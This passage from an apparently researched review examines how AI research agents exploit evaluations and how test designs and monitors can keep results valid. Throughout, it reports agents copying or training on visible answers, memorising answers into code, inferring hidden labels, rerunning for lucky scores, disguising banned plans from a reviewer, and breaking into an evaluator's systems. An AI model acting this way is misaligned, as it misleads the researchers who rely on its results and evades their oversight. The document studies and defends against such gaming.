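An attack with random answers would fail on these puzzles because each answer is a whole grid of coloured squares, and a random grid is almost certainly wrong. Neither paper measures how much overfitting occurred. Comparing private-set and public-set scores wouldn't show this either, because the public tasks were generally easier.

*ARC Prize 2025* reports that, for the second version, ARC Prize keeps the 120 tasks that decide the final result out of the interim scoring. *ARC Prize 2024* had said that such a split would eliminate the risk of overfitting to the final set, and within a single contest it does. But if a later contest uses the same 120 tasks, its competitors will already know which approaches scored well on them, and information about the set will begin to leak again, although much more slowly.

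## What AI research agents do with access to evaluation data

An agent exploits a test when it raises its score in a way that doesn't make the method better on new cases. Researchers often call this reward hacking. Agents overfitted when Bertran and colleagues told them to maximise a validation score at all costs, but an agent may also exploit a test because a user keeps demanding a higher score, or without any encouragement. How it can do so depends on whether it has access to the answers, only the scores, or the internet, where someone may have posted the answers.

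### Answers in the workspace

People increasingly leave the evaluation data, including the answers, in a coding agent's working folder and judge its progress only by the score. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the user keeps asking for a higher score. In the first experiment, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs to make a yes-or-no prediction from census records. The agents had 600 records for training and another 200, with visible answers, that determined the public score. A further 200 records were hidden from the agents. Each model had five runs of up to ten rounds. All ten runs reached a public score of 100%, but accuracy on the hidden records averaged about 81%. GPT-5.4 usually exploited the answers in the first or second round, and Claude Opus 4.6 in the third or fourth.

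The researchers then built AgentPressureBench from 34 Kaggle tasks involving tables, text and images. They ran 13 models three times on each task, for a total of 1,326 runs of up to 30 rounds each. After each round, the agent received its public score and a demand for a better one, such as "This still is not enough!!!" A language model judged the agents' work and found exploits in 403 runs, or 30%, spread over all 34 tasks. (The paper's conclusion gives 462, but the rates it reports for each family of models fit 403.) People checked a sample of the judge's verdicts and found that it had missed 15 exploits and wrongly flagged two, so the true number may be somewhat higher.

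Most of the exploits were crude. In about half of the rounds with an exploit, the agent copied the visible answers into its predictions, and in nearly half it trained its program on them. OpenAI's models mostly copied the answers, while Anthropic's mostly trained on them. Copying usually produces a perfect score, which should make a user suspicious. Training can raise the score more gradually, so it is harder to notice without reading the code.

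Stronger models exploited the answers more often. Chen, Lau and colleagues ranked the models by their performance on the hidden data and compared this ranking with how often each model exploited the answers. The correlation was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after thirty. GPT-5.4 exploited the answers in 97% of its runs, and Llama 3.3 70B never did. The 13 models come from only four families, so the correlation may partly reflect how each company trains its models. Still, the results give no reason to expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

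To measure the effect of pressure, the researchers varied the user's tone in a smaller experiment with four of the stronger models and three tasks, which gave 12 runs for each tone. By the fifth round, 3 of the 12 runs contained an exploit when the user was polite, 9 when the user was as demanding as in the main experiment, and 5 when the user was abusive. Pressure evidently makes exploits appear sooner, but 12 runs per tone are too few to tell whether an abusive user has less effect than a demanding one.

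The wording of the task mattered too. With the original prompt, which did not forbid using the answers, all 12 runs eventually exploited them. When the prompt described the answers as part of a held-out test, 9 did. When it explicitly banned using them for training, tuning or prediction, only one did. This is a large drop, but one run in 12 is compatible with a true rate from 0.2% to 38%. Claude Opus 4.6 interpreted the milder wording strangely in a task about locating characters in images of Japanese writing. It decided that it shouldn't train on the answers, then copied them into its predictions, scoring 1.00 on the public data and 0.01 on the hidden data.

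### Exploits that nobody asked for

Agents also exploit tests when nobody is pressing them, although estimates of how often range from about 3% to more than half of runs.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) gives the lowest estimate for whole research tasks. In 312 separate runs, agents were given the same prompt to improve a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late. They had one file of labelled flights for training and another for evaluation, with written rules explaining what each was for. Ten runs broke the rules, either by training on the evaluation file or by computing features from the whole batch of flights they were supposed to predict one by one. Those ten included the seven highest-scoring runs, so anyone who chose the program with the highest score would have chosen one from a run that broke the rules.

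The scores came from a sealed holdout of a million flights that no agent had seen, so they did not reveal which programs had broken the rules by training on the evaluation file. That file covered the same year as the holdout, so training on it gave a program more relevant data and probably did make it better at predicting that year's flights. In that sense there was nothing wrong with the result, but the comparison with programs that had followed the rules was unfair.

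*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) found a much higher rate of shortcut use. The researchers ran seven agents on artificial datasets, each with a planted shortcut that worked on the public test and failed on a hidden one. In one dataset, many rows shared a source, such as a user or device, and part of the value to be predicted depended on that source. The public test contained the same sources as the training data, so a program could look up that part instead of predicting it. The lookup failed on the hidden test, which contained only new sources. The researchers' AI judges concluded that 60% of runs had exploited a shortcut when the prompt asked only for a good score.

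Some of these cases are debatable. Looking up a known user is sensible if the program will serve the same users later, and the basic prompt did not rule this out. But when the prompt warned against overlapping sources, duplicated rows and similar shortcuts, the rate fell only to 54%. Most of the reduction came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62% to 38%. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference. In most runs with an exploit, the agents had recognised the shortcut in their notes or reasoning.

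The explicit ban in AgentPressureBench seems to have worked much better than this warning. One possible reason is that copying an answer is obviously cheating, whereas using a pattern in the training data looks like ordinary modelling. But the result for the ban comes from only 12 runs, while the BaitBench comparison covers more than 1,200. BaitBench's instructions also always banned using the public test's answers, yet on a dataset of pure noise, agents often read those answers and used them to compare candidate programs. The judges did not count this as an exploit unless it affected the submitted program.

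Some violations look like mistakes. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), agents had to improve small language models, and their notes showed that they knew not to train on test data. GPT-5.1 Codex Max still did so repeatedly on one benchmark, because the public copy of the evaluation data was labeled "train". A careful researcher might have checked. This differs from copying a file of answers, though it damages the score just as much.

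*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that 17 models used exploits without being prompted in 30.5% of attempts at open-ended research tasks and 2.9% of attempts at narrower ones. On other tasks, where the researchers had allowed exploits, the models used them successfully in 74.6% of attempts.

These studies can't be used to rank the effects of instruction, pressure and free choice. The rate of unprompted exploitation in BaitBench is twice the rate under pressure in AgentPressureBench, mainly because the two benchmarks offer different temptations and count different things as exploits. Comparisons within a study are more informative. In AgentPressureBench, the same models exploited the same tasks sooner when the user was more demanding.

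### The same task with the answers removed

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) compared what agents did before and after the researchers removed the answers. The agents worked on a program for an app that checks whether people have memorised the Quran. From an automatic transcript of a recording, the program had to identify the verses and divide the text between them, or report that the recording was not a recitation. Two agents, Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.8) and Codex (with GPT-5.5), had three runs each, with a limit of 30 experiments or one hour. Nobody demanded a higher score between rounds.

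In the first study, the score came from the same 258 recordings the agents were working with, and an error report showed the correct verses whenever a program got them wrong. The score was the sum of three kinds of error. A program that did nothing scored 2, and a perfect one would score about 0. Codex's programs averaged 0.007 and Claude's 0.078.

Codex's lead was much smaller when Claude stopped, after 12 or 13 experiments. Codex continued to lower its score, partly by writing the answers to individual recordings into its code. Its three finished programs contained 39, 19 and 41 verse numbers, while Claude's contained none. A few of these numbers may have had a legitimate purpose, but the researchers attribute much of Codex's advantage to memorised answers. The agents' instructions were to lower the score, and did not forbid writing answers into the code.

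For the second study, the researchers let the agents work with 151 recordings and kept 107 hidden. They told the agents about the split, removed the correct verses from the error reports, and isolated each run from the others. Isolation was necessary because a Codex run in an early attempt had found and read another agent's unfinished program, and Claude had twice saved notes for future runs. The researchers discarded the contaminated attempts and started again.

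This time, Codex's programs contained no memorised verse numbers. They also identified and divided verses in the hidden recordings more accurately than Claude's, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.121. Codex did worse on the full score (0.251 against 0.121), but only because one of its programs classified a recording that was not a recitation as one. The hidden set had only two such recordings, so this mistake added 0.5 to that program's score.

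Codex had written a good general algorithm and added memorised answers to it, although after the first study the researchers had expected its work to transfer badly. The original score reflected both the algorithm and the memorised answers, so the researchers could not use it to judge the algorithm alone. An inflated score is therefore poor evidence that a method is good, but it doesn't show that the method is bad.

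The researchers changed four things at once, so they can't tell which change stopped the memorising. Removing the answers from the error reports would have made memorising difficult, and scoring the programs on hidden recordings would have made it pointless, even for an agent that ignored the announcement. Three runs per agent on one task are also too few to show that Codex generally memorises more than Claude.

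### When agents see only scores

Keeping the answers on another computer prevents copying, but Anthropic's study of automated alignment research, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), shows how much agents can do with scores alone. The researchers gave agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model has to teach a stronger one. They use this as a stand-in for a future in which people will have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

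The weak teacher labels examples, often wrongly, and the strong student trains with those labels. If the student merely copies its teacher, it inherits the mistakes. A good training method lets it use what it already knows to do better. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score),

where the ceiling is what the student would score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A student no better than its teacher gets 0.

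The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, about 800 hours combined, and reached 0.97. The computing and model use cost about $18,000. Each agent had its own starting direction, such as reweighting the training data, and could read the others' findings and code.

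The human and AI efforts were not equal, because the agents worked for many more hours and could invent new methods. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and were scored on the same test data that produced the final figure of 0.97, so that figure isn't an independent test result. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set essentially a validation set. The agents also shared their findings, so each could benefit from the others' scores.

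The agents found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- They found patterns in the data. In a set of mathematics problems, the most common answer was usually right, so an agent could ignore the teacher. In a programming set, agents could group solutions by the model that had probably written them and work out which groups were more often correct.
- They ran the programs they were supposed to judge, which revealed whether the code worked without any help from the teacher or the student.
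- They repeated training with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of a run) and kept the luckiest result, sometimes using it to train the next generation of models.
- They inferred some of the hidden labels from the way scores changed between submissions.

None of the researchers had predicted these exploits, and the agents found new ones after each repair. The researchers used only the chat data for the main search because the mathematics and programming sets were so easy to exploit. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers detected and disqualified entries that used such exploits. That makes the 0.97 more credible, although they may have missed some.

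Limiting submissions made the exploits rare only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work, which is too few for practical research. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. A limit does not control how agents use the scores they receive. They can do most of their development without the scoring service and save their submissions for the questions that matter most, including which random seed was luckiest and how a doubtful item is labeled.

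The best evidence that the agents had found real improvements came from testing two of their chat-task methods on mathematics and programming data. The researchers could retune the settings but not change the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, and even the programming score was about twice the human baseline. A lucky seed or a leaked label from the chat data could not have produced these results, because neither would help with different questions. The second method reached 0.75 in mathematics but lowered performance in programming, probably because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much weaker there.

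The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods with Anthropic's production training system on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. The score improved by half a percentage point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as a trial of the most effective method, but according to the technical report, the method tested had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. The trial therefore gives little evidence about the method that reached 0.97. It also used only one simple way of reading the larger model's preferences, which the researchers suspect was the main problem. It is still the only test under realistic conditions, and it gives no evidence that a method found on small models will help with large ones.

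### When agents can search the web

An agent with internet access may find the answers to a published test while taking it. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI (2025) looked for this in the records of search agents working on three popular benchmarks. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found the dataset with its answers on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. The agents often remarked in their reasoning that they had found the question and its answer. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. This changes the score on a whole benchmark by less than half a percentage point, which could still change the order of two closely matched models. Blocking one site also does not remove copies elsewhere.

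The problem is worse for older tests that many websites have copied. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined six medical benchmarks in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. Their main agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, which draws on medical exams. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from MedQA, another exam-based test.

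Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%. This figure seems to come from a set of 149 difficult questions, on which the agent scored 24.8% overall but 20.8% on the questions for which its searches found no suspicious pages. However, those questions may have been harder. On MedQA, the agent scored higher on the questions without suspicious pages than it did overall. Running the same questions again with the leaked pages blocked, as Han and colleagues did, would give a better estimate.

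Anthropic checked how much leaked answers had raised its models' scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. Testers can't prevent contamination by switching off the internet, because the test measures searching. In its revised report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it flagged 11 unintended solutions in tests where several copies of the model worked together. When it blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the model still got eight right, and its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also flagged 11 such solutions for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, which got five right on the rerun, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

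The leaks therefore made little difference to either score, but one way the model found answers is more worrying. As an example of a model locating encrypted answers, Prasad and colleagues cite Anthropic's March 2026 account of the model's awareness that it was being evaluated. Encryption keeps an answer from turning up in an ordinary search, but a test's designers can't assume an agent will overlook the encrypted file.

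In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers from METR and Redwood Research, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

### Which condition each kind of access breaks

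A test is valid only if its answers are secret, it is used once, and its cases resemble those the claim covers. If the agent's workspace contains the answers, the public score doesn't show how the program will do on new data, whether or not the agent meant to cheat. A second set of answers that the agent can't reach still gives a valid estimate. Chen, Lau and colleagues used such a set to find that a program with a perfect public score was right only 81% of the time.

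An agent that can see its scores can use the test set more than once, which violates the single-use requirement. If the scores are detailed enough for the agent to infer labels, the labels are no longer secret either. Testing on fresh data from the same source would correct for leaked labels and for seeds that scored well by luck, because both affect results on particular test items.

Fresh data from the same source would not correct for the patterns that Anthropic's agents found in the mathematics and programming sets. Those patterns also held in the harder questions that the researchers had set aside to test generalisation. Test sets with these patterns don't meet the requirement to resemble real use, where the most common answer may be wrong and nobody may know which model wrote a program. BaitBench's repeated sources cause the same problem if the program being tested will have to handle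 new users. Researchers need test cases from a different source to expose such shortcuts.

Internet access breaks secrecy during the test, so it can spoil a system's score even if the developers never saw the answers. It can also weaken the test's resemblance to real use, because a doctor's question about a new patient has no answer key online. A system that succeeds on the test by finding an answer key will do worse in practice. An agent that gains access to the scorer creates a different problem, because all three conditions assume that the score is an accurate count of correct answers.

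Telling an agent not to exploit a test may make exploits rarer, but it doesn't restore any of these conditions. In the flight study, all ten runs that broke rules had been given the rules in writing, and it was impossible to tell from their scores on the sealed holdout which rules they had broken.

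## Designs that keep an agent's test result valid

Written rules do not reliably stop agents from exploiting a test, so researchers have to build tests in which exploits are impossible, useless or easy to detect. Chen and colleagues tried all three approaches in Anthropic's August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers. The agents in the study searched for training methods that reduce sycophancy and nine other kinds of misbehaviour.

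### What the agents could see

For each kind of misbehaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent's briefing defined the misbehaviour, named the three to five benchmarks that determined the score, and gave the untrained model's result on each benchmark. The agents could search the web and read one another's findings, but they never saw the questions used for scoring.

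An agent submitted a trained model to a separate evaluator, which tested it and returned the scores. In Anthropic's April study, agents had submitted answers to the test questions instead, and some worked out hidden labels from how their scores changed. Working out labels this way is much harder with a submitted model, because further training changes its answers to many questions at once.

The researchers also held back one benchmark for each kind of misbehaviour. Their account is inconsistent about whether the agents knew this. According to the main text, the briefing never mentioned a held-out benchmark, but an appendix describes a note that did. Either way, the agents did not know which benchmark it was and received no scores on it, so they could not tune their methods to it.

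How much a held-out benchmark can reveal depends on how much it differs from the benchmarks the agents were optimising. The held-out benchmark for prompt injection used a different format, testing models while they were using tools. The one for power seeking consisted of other games from the same collection as the optimised benchmark, so a method that exploited a quirk of that collection could have passed both tests.

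The held-out questions belonged to the evaluator's user account, and file permissions stopped the agents' account from reading them. This is stronger than telling the agents not to read the questions, but it protects only that copy. The held-out benchmarks come from published papers, so an agent that guessed which one the researchers had chosen could have searched for it online. File permissions also fail if an agent breaks into the evaluator's account, and the July attack on Hugging Face makes that risk hard to dismiss.

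### Papers before results, and checks on the code

Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper describing the method, the data, the settings and the reasons for expecting the method to work. The system froze this paper before any result existed and later posted the same text with the score. As with preregistration, the agent could not rewrite its reasoning to fit the outcome. The frozen papers also leave a record of how many methods an agent tried, which published research usually lacks, though they don't stop an agent from trying many methods and keeping the luckiest.

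A monitor, also running Claude Opus 4.8, then read the code. It rejected any method that used benchmark data, used a larger model to generate data, or trained on material that the agent or another leading model had written. A second monitor compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the paper left out details needed to repeat the run. The evaluator scored only approved code, and any edit required a new approval.

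These checks can catch a program that loads forbidden data. They are less useful against selection, because a setting that an agent kept after five lucky runs looks the same in the code as one it chose for good reasons. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agents may also miss the same problems they do.

### The final audit

The researchers used the Petri audit, which consists of AI-invented conversations, as the last test. They took the leading methods from each search and chose the one that scored best on the held-out benchmark. They acknowledge that this made the benchmark a validation set for that choice. They didn't use Petri scores to select anything, so Petri remained an independent test.

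The researchers reported results on the held-out benchmarks for the method that had led each search before they made any such choice. That method beat the untrained model for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. If training had made no difference on these benchmarks, the chance of ten wins out of ten would be about 1 in 1,000. In Petri, the chosen methods also did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison.

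Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote Petri's conversations and scored the replies, so any bias in its scoring affects the results. But the agents never received Petri scores in the main experiments, so they could have exploited such a bias only by accident.

Another experiment in the same study lacked that protection. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve the alignment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, testing more than 50 solutions over about 60 hours and using Petri scores to guide the search. The best solution reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% is a validation score because it comes from the audit that the agent was optimising.

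### What the agents tried anyway

After each run, an AI monitor read the agents' full records, including their reasoning, and rated each part for signs of cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the suspicious records in full. It confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had simply run the same model again in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent imitated a benchmark's format in its training data, and in eight it tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. (Some agents did more than one of these.)

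Only one of the 39 reached the top three in its search. It was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked, and the researchers did not report any of the 39 as their best method.

The true number may be higher, because 39 counts only the cases the monitor caught. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents were not trying hard to evade detection. In the examples they quote, the agents had written down their intentions. If an agent kept such plans out of its reasoning, the monitor could judge only its actions, and a second run of the same model may look like an ordinary check for noise.

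Choosing the best-scoring method from a search inflates its score even when the agents don't cheat. The researchers compared the agents' best methods with 30 ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, covering seven of the ten kinds of misbehaviour. The agents' best method won on all seven. But the researchers note that its score is biased upwards because it was the best of about 150 scored methods. The human researchers also couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

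If 150 methods each had a true score of 60% on three benchmarks of 200 questions each, and made their errors independently, the highest average score would be about 5 points too high. Comparing the agents' and humans' methods on the held-out benchmark would avoid this bias, because the agents did not use that benchmark to pick their winning method.

### Repeating a result from a short description

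Researchers do not always have a hidden test left to use. Bertran and colleagues propose a check that needs only the training data and the validation set that the agent has already used:

1. An agent develops a model, using the validation set as often as it likes.
2. A second agent reads the records of that work and describes the method in at most 128 tokens.
3. A fresh agent receives the description and the training data, but no validation data, and trains its own model.
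4. The researchers score both models on the validation set. If the original scores more than 5% higher than the copy, the result fails.

The 5% is relative, so an original that scores 80% fails if its copy scores below about 76%.

This approach assumes that a good method can usually be described briefly. One description, for a task of judging whether film reviews were positive, named a ready-made language model and gave the learning rate, the batch size and a few other settings. A fresh agent could match the original result from that description alone. The fresh agent doesn't have the validation examples, so any advantage that came from knowing particular ones should disappear.

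Bertran and colleagues tested this on the 102 models from their experiment in which agents could see the validation data and were told to maximise the score. Many of those agents had trained on the validation examples. The reproduction test flagged all 38 overfitted models and 6 of the other 64.

This is strong evidence that the test can catch an agent that trains on the answers, but the overfitting was deliberate and severe. For some tasks, the researchers encouraged it by shrinking the validation set, in one case to 200 images, or adding wrong labels. If careful tuning inflated a score by two or three points, the score would usually stay within the 5% tolerance. The 102 models are also not independent trials, because many are successive versions from the same run.

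False alarms matter more when overfitting is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models are overfitted and the rates from the experiment hold. The test would flag all 10, along with about 93 sound models, so only about one flag in ten would be correct. A flag is therefore a reason to test the model on fresh data before rejecting it. Some false alarms probably come from methods that are hard to describe briefly. In ordinary runs without access to the validation data, 3 of 41 models failed the test with descriptions of up to 64 tokens. All three were in image tasks where the description had left out necessary details.

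The test assumes that information about the validation set can reach the second model only through the description. As with the one-bit ladder, this assumption fails if the agent's language model has memorised the validation data. A pretrained model that the agent downloads could carry the same information, so the researchers made agents train from scratch on ImageNet.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 128-token description can encode about 2,100 bits, enough for the answers to 2,100 yes-or-no questions. Those answers are useless to the fresh agent because it doesn't have the questions. But because the description can hold so much information, its mathematical guarantee is weak. With 5,000 validation items, the margin is about 39 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for the one-bit ladder after seven improvements. The evidence for the reproduction test is therefore mostly experimental.

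Testing whether a fresh agent can copy a program without validation data would not detect a shortcut that exists in the training data. A program that recognises repeated users, like those in the BaitBench study, needs no validation data, so the agent could copy it perfectly even though the program would fail on new users.

### A test that the agents did not know existed

In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept a whole suite of tests secret from their agents. Four agents running Claude Opus 5.5 had 104 hours to improve Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model not yet trained to follow instructions. The agents could request scores on a development suite of six tasks, and received every marked answer. The secret suite had six matching tasks with different material, such as later mathematics contests and the other half of a collection of logic puzzles.

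Before starting, the researchers decided that the team's submission would be chosen using the development suite and its result measured on the held-out suite. Their software also deleted any row of training text that contained at least half of the 13-word sequences in a question from either suite, and showed the agents only the number of rows removed. This filter catches copied questions but would miss a translation or a thorough paraphrase, and it skips questions shorter than 13 words.

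The agents noticed that the best score in a search tends to be a lucky one. They retested 23 of their leading models, and in 19 cases the first score was higher than the average of the later ones, though the average difference across all 23 was only 0.4 points. Averaging repeated tests corrects for this luck. Some of the agents in Anthropic's study had instead repeated their tests to keep the highest score, which makes the result depend more on luck.

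On the held-out suite, the submission scored 46.7, the original model 8.7, and the developer's instruction-trained version 48.0. Luck or leaked feedback cannot plausibly explain a 38-point gain on tests the agents did not know about. The comparison with the developer's version is much less certain, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from −4.0 to +1.3 points.

The suite could not rank the agents' own submissions either. The team's choice had the best development score, but another agent's submission scored 47.2 on the held-out suite, half a point higher than the team's. The standard error of the team's score was 1.3 points, so this lead is too small to show which model is better. Keeping a test secret protects it from the agents but does not make it more precise, which requires more questions or more repeats.

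After the campaign, the researchers scored the models again, allowing longer answers and using a single sampling setting. The change was reasonable, because two other versions of the model that reason at length had often run out of space. Under the new settings, the submission scored 48.2 and the developer's instruction-trained version 47.9, and the paper's abstract gives these figures. The interval for the difference still included zero (−2.0 to +2.6), so neither measurement shows that one model is better. But hiding a test from agents does not limit the analytic flexibility of the people who score it, and here a change the researchers had not planned turned a small deficit into a small lead.

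A held-out suite that matches the development suite can also repeat its imbalances. The agents had trained their models on examples from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks that supplied one of the six development scores. Their submission then beat the developer's version on two other types of ALFWorld task in the held-out suite. Without the ALFWorld tasks, it would have trailed by 4.2 points. The held-out suite confirmed that the skill carried over to new tasks, but the strong ALFWorld result still offset weaker ones in mathematics and logic.

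### Reading what the agents did

Hiding the test questions does not keep a result valid if an agent can pass by an unintended route. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, used an AI tool to search the records of its past tests for such cases. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that the most affected test was CVE-Bench, in which agents must attack a server through a specified security flaw. Agents passed by cheating in at least 4.8% of attempts, for instance by overloading the server until it crashed. On the two other tests they list, each kind of cheating accounted for at least 0.1% to 0.3% of attempts.

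CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends using AI to review transcripts, because people cannot read them all and spot checks miss rare behaviour. It suggests starting with overly suspicious AI reviewers, having people check what they flag, and then refining the reviewers' instructions. Combining several reviewers reduces the effect of one reviewer's mistakes. CAISI's reviewers also became more reliable when given the intended solutions, although a reviewer that knows the expected answer might mistake an original solution for cheating.

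CAISI also recommends closing loopholes before the test starts. It now runs its coding tests without internet access, and in cybersecurity tests it allows access only for installing software and visiting approved sites. Test designers can stop agents from editing the files used for scoring, delete old code histories that contain the solution, and add hidden checks. A program hard-coded with the expected output for one input will fail a hidden check that uses another. These repairs work against known exploits, but in Anthropic's April study the agents found new ones after each repair. Removing internet access can also make a test less realistic, since people doing the same work would look things up.

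An agent's instructions should list all the rules that the evaluators will enforce and no others. CAISI used to tell agents not to look up further information about a security flaw, which ruled out downloading the affected program's source code, something a human researcher would normally do. The new rules allow the download but forbid searching for a ready-made attack. An attempt also fails if the agent crashes the server without using the specified flaw. If violations are common, a second AI can check each attempt and fail those that break the rules.

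Publishing transcripts lets outsiders look for problems that the evaluators missed. After people discovered that agents could find solutions in the code histories of SWE-bench, a programming test, they used the test's public records to check how much this had affected the leaderboard. CAISI learned from other evaluators' transcripts that those evaluators had run the same test without internet access, which CAISI had allowed. If some questions must stay secret, evaluators can publish transcripts for a representative sample.

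Transcript reviews, code monitors and comparisons between paper and code all inspect an agent's methods, which outcome tests were supposed to make unnecessary. CAISI (2025) expects more of this inspection because evaluators increasingly want to know how agents solved their tasks. It is narrower than peer review because it checks facts, such as whether a program read the answer file, whereas peer reviewers also judge matters on which experts can reasonably disagree, such as whether an analysis used the right control variables. Researchers can also plant forbidden actions to measure how well a monitor detects them.

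A monitor still has to recognise an exploit, whereas a sealed test from a different source can reveal an inflated score even if nobody knows how the agent inflated it. If researchers can use only one, the sealed test is usually better. Monitors are most useful in cases like the flight-delay study, where programs that had broken the rules also did well on the sealed holdout.

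## What a passed test does not show about the method

If a method passes a sealed test that nobody has exploited, the score is good evidence that the finished method will be right about as often on new cases of the same kind. The score is much weaker evidence about why the method works, how well it will do on other kinds of cases, or which part of it is responsible for its success.

### Prediction and accommodation

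Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a theory gains more support from predicting a fact than from accommodating it, which means fitting a fact already known. Some have argued that only predicted facts can support a theory, while others, including John Maynard Keynes, have argued that it makes no difference whether the theory or the fact came first. *State of the field*, a 2013 survey of the debate, considers a scientist who presents a result she already had as if she had predicted it. The deception seems to make her results less credible, which is hard to explain unless prediction gives a theory more support than accommodation.

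Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the difference between prediction and accommodation to overfitting. They suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when the theorist does nothing to avoid fitting the noise in the data. Suppose ten evenly spaced measurements follow a straight line, with random errors of about one unit. One researcher draws the best straight line through them, and another finds a ninth-degree curve that passes exactly through all ten. When both predict the next measurement, the line is typically wrong by about 1.2 units and the curve by about 430.

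A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through any ten points, so someone who knew how the second researcher chose the curve would not need the eleventh measurement. On this account, a successful prediction matters most to people who can't see how a theory was built, as readers of an AI agent's report usually can't.

A method that relies on an irrelevant pattern will still pass if the test contains the pattern too, as BaitBench's public test did. The philosopher Deborah Mayo has a stricter requirement, called severe testing, under which passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed had it been false. The same test can be severe for one claim and weak for another. Suppose a program that has learned the physics of molecules has a 95% chance of passing a test, one that relies on remembered examples has a 90% chance, and one that guesses has almost none. A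 pass practically rules out guessing. But if someone initially thought it equally likely that the program had learned physics or was relying on remembered examples, a pass raises the probability that it learned physics only from 50% to about 51%.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A machine-learning model can get its answers from a pattern that happens to accompany the right ones, which is called shortcut learning. Researchers can detect it by changing the feature that should determine the answer and checking whether the prediction changes too. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, ran this test on four programs, including AlphaFold3, that predict the shape of a protein together with a ligand, a small molecule that binds to it. On a standard benchmark, AlphaFold3 had placed about 81% of ligands within 2 Å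 of their measured positions, compared with 38% for the best earlier program.

The first target was CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. ATP has a negative charge, and positively charged residues help hold it in its pocket. The researchers identified 11 residues that touch ATP and replaced them all in three ways. In one version, they used glycine, which has almost no side chain to hold the ATP. In another, they filled the pocket with phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water. In the third, they chose residues as different as possible from the originals in size and polarity.

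With glycine, all four programs still put the ATP in essentially the same position. With phenylalanine, two of them still put it entirely inside the pocket, although there was no longer room. Some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms. Masters and colleagues then repeated the three changes on 285 other complexes, using only AlphaFold3. More than half of the ligands it had placed correctly stayed in the same position, whichever change the researchers made.

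Some of the changes made ATP binding less plausible than others did. In the researchers' own physical simulations, ATP stayed bound to the original protein 61% of the time and to the glycine version 42% of the time, so the programs were not clearly wrong to leave it in place after the glycine change. ATP never stayed bound to the other two versions, and the evidence against the programs is strongest for those, although it comes from simulation and basic chemistry rather than laboratory measurements of the altered proteins.

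Masters and colleagues suggest that this happens because most of these programs look up related proteins and use their sequences and structures as a guide. Changing 11 residues hardly affects which relatives the search finds, so the program receives nearly the same information as before. Relying on relatives works well for natural proteins, whose relatives usually bind the same molecules in the same place, but it fails when someone destroys the binding site and leaves the rest of the protein alone.

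The programs did respond to some changes. When the researchers added methyl groups to glucose, which weakens its binding to a protein, AlphaFold3 gradually moved the sugar out of the protein's pocket. Chai-1 moved it out after the first methyl group. The paper treats this as the expected response, but in the simulations glucose stayed bound 81% of the time with one methyl group and 6% with two, so a program can respond in the right direction but by the wrong amount.

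In *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, Hasyim (2026) sampled the full range of shapes that a newer program, Boltz-2, treats as plausible, including rare ones. Some of the changes of shape were physically realistic, but the program favoured shapes close to those in its training data. Hasyim concludes that it has both learned some physics and memorised examples. The balance probably varies between proteins, which an average score can't show.

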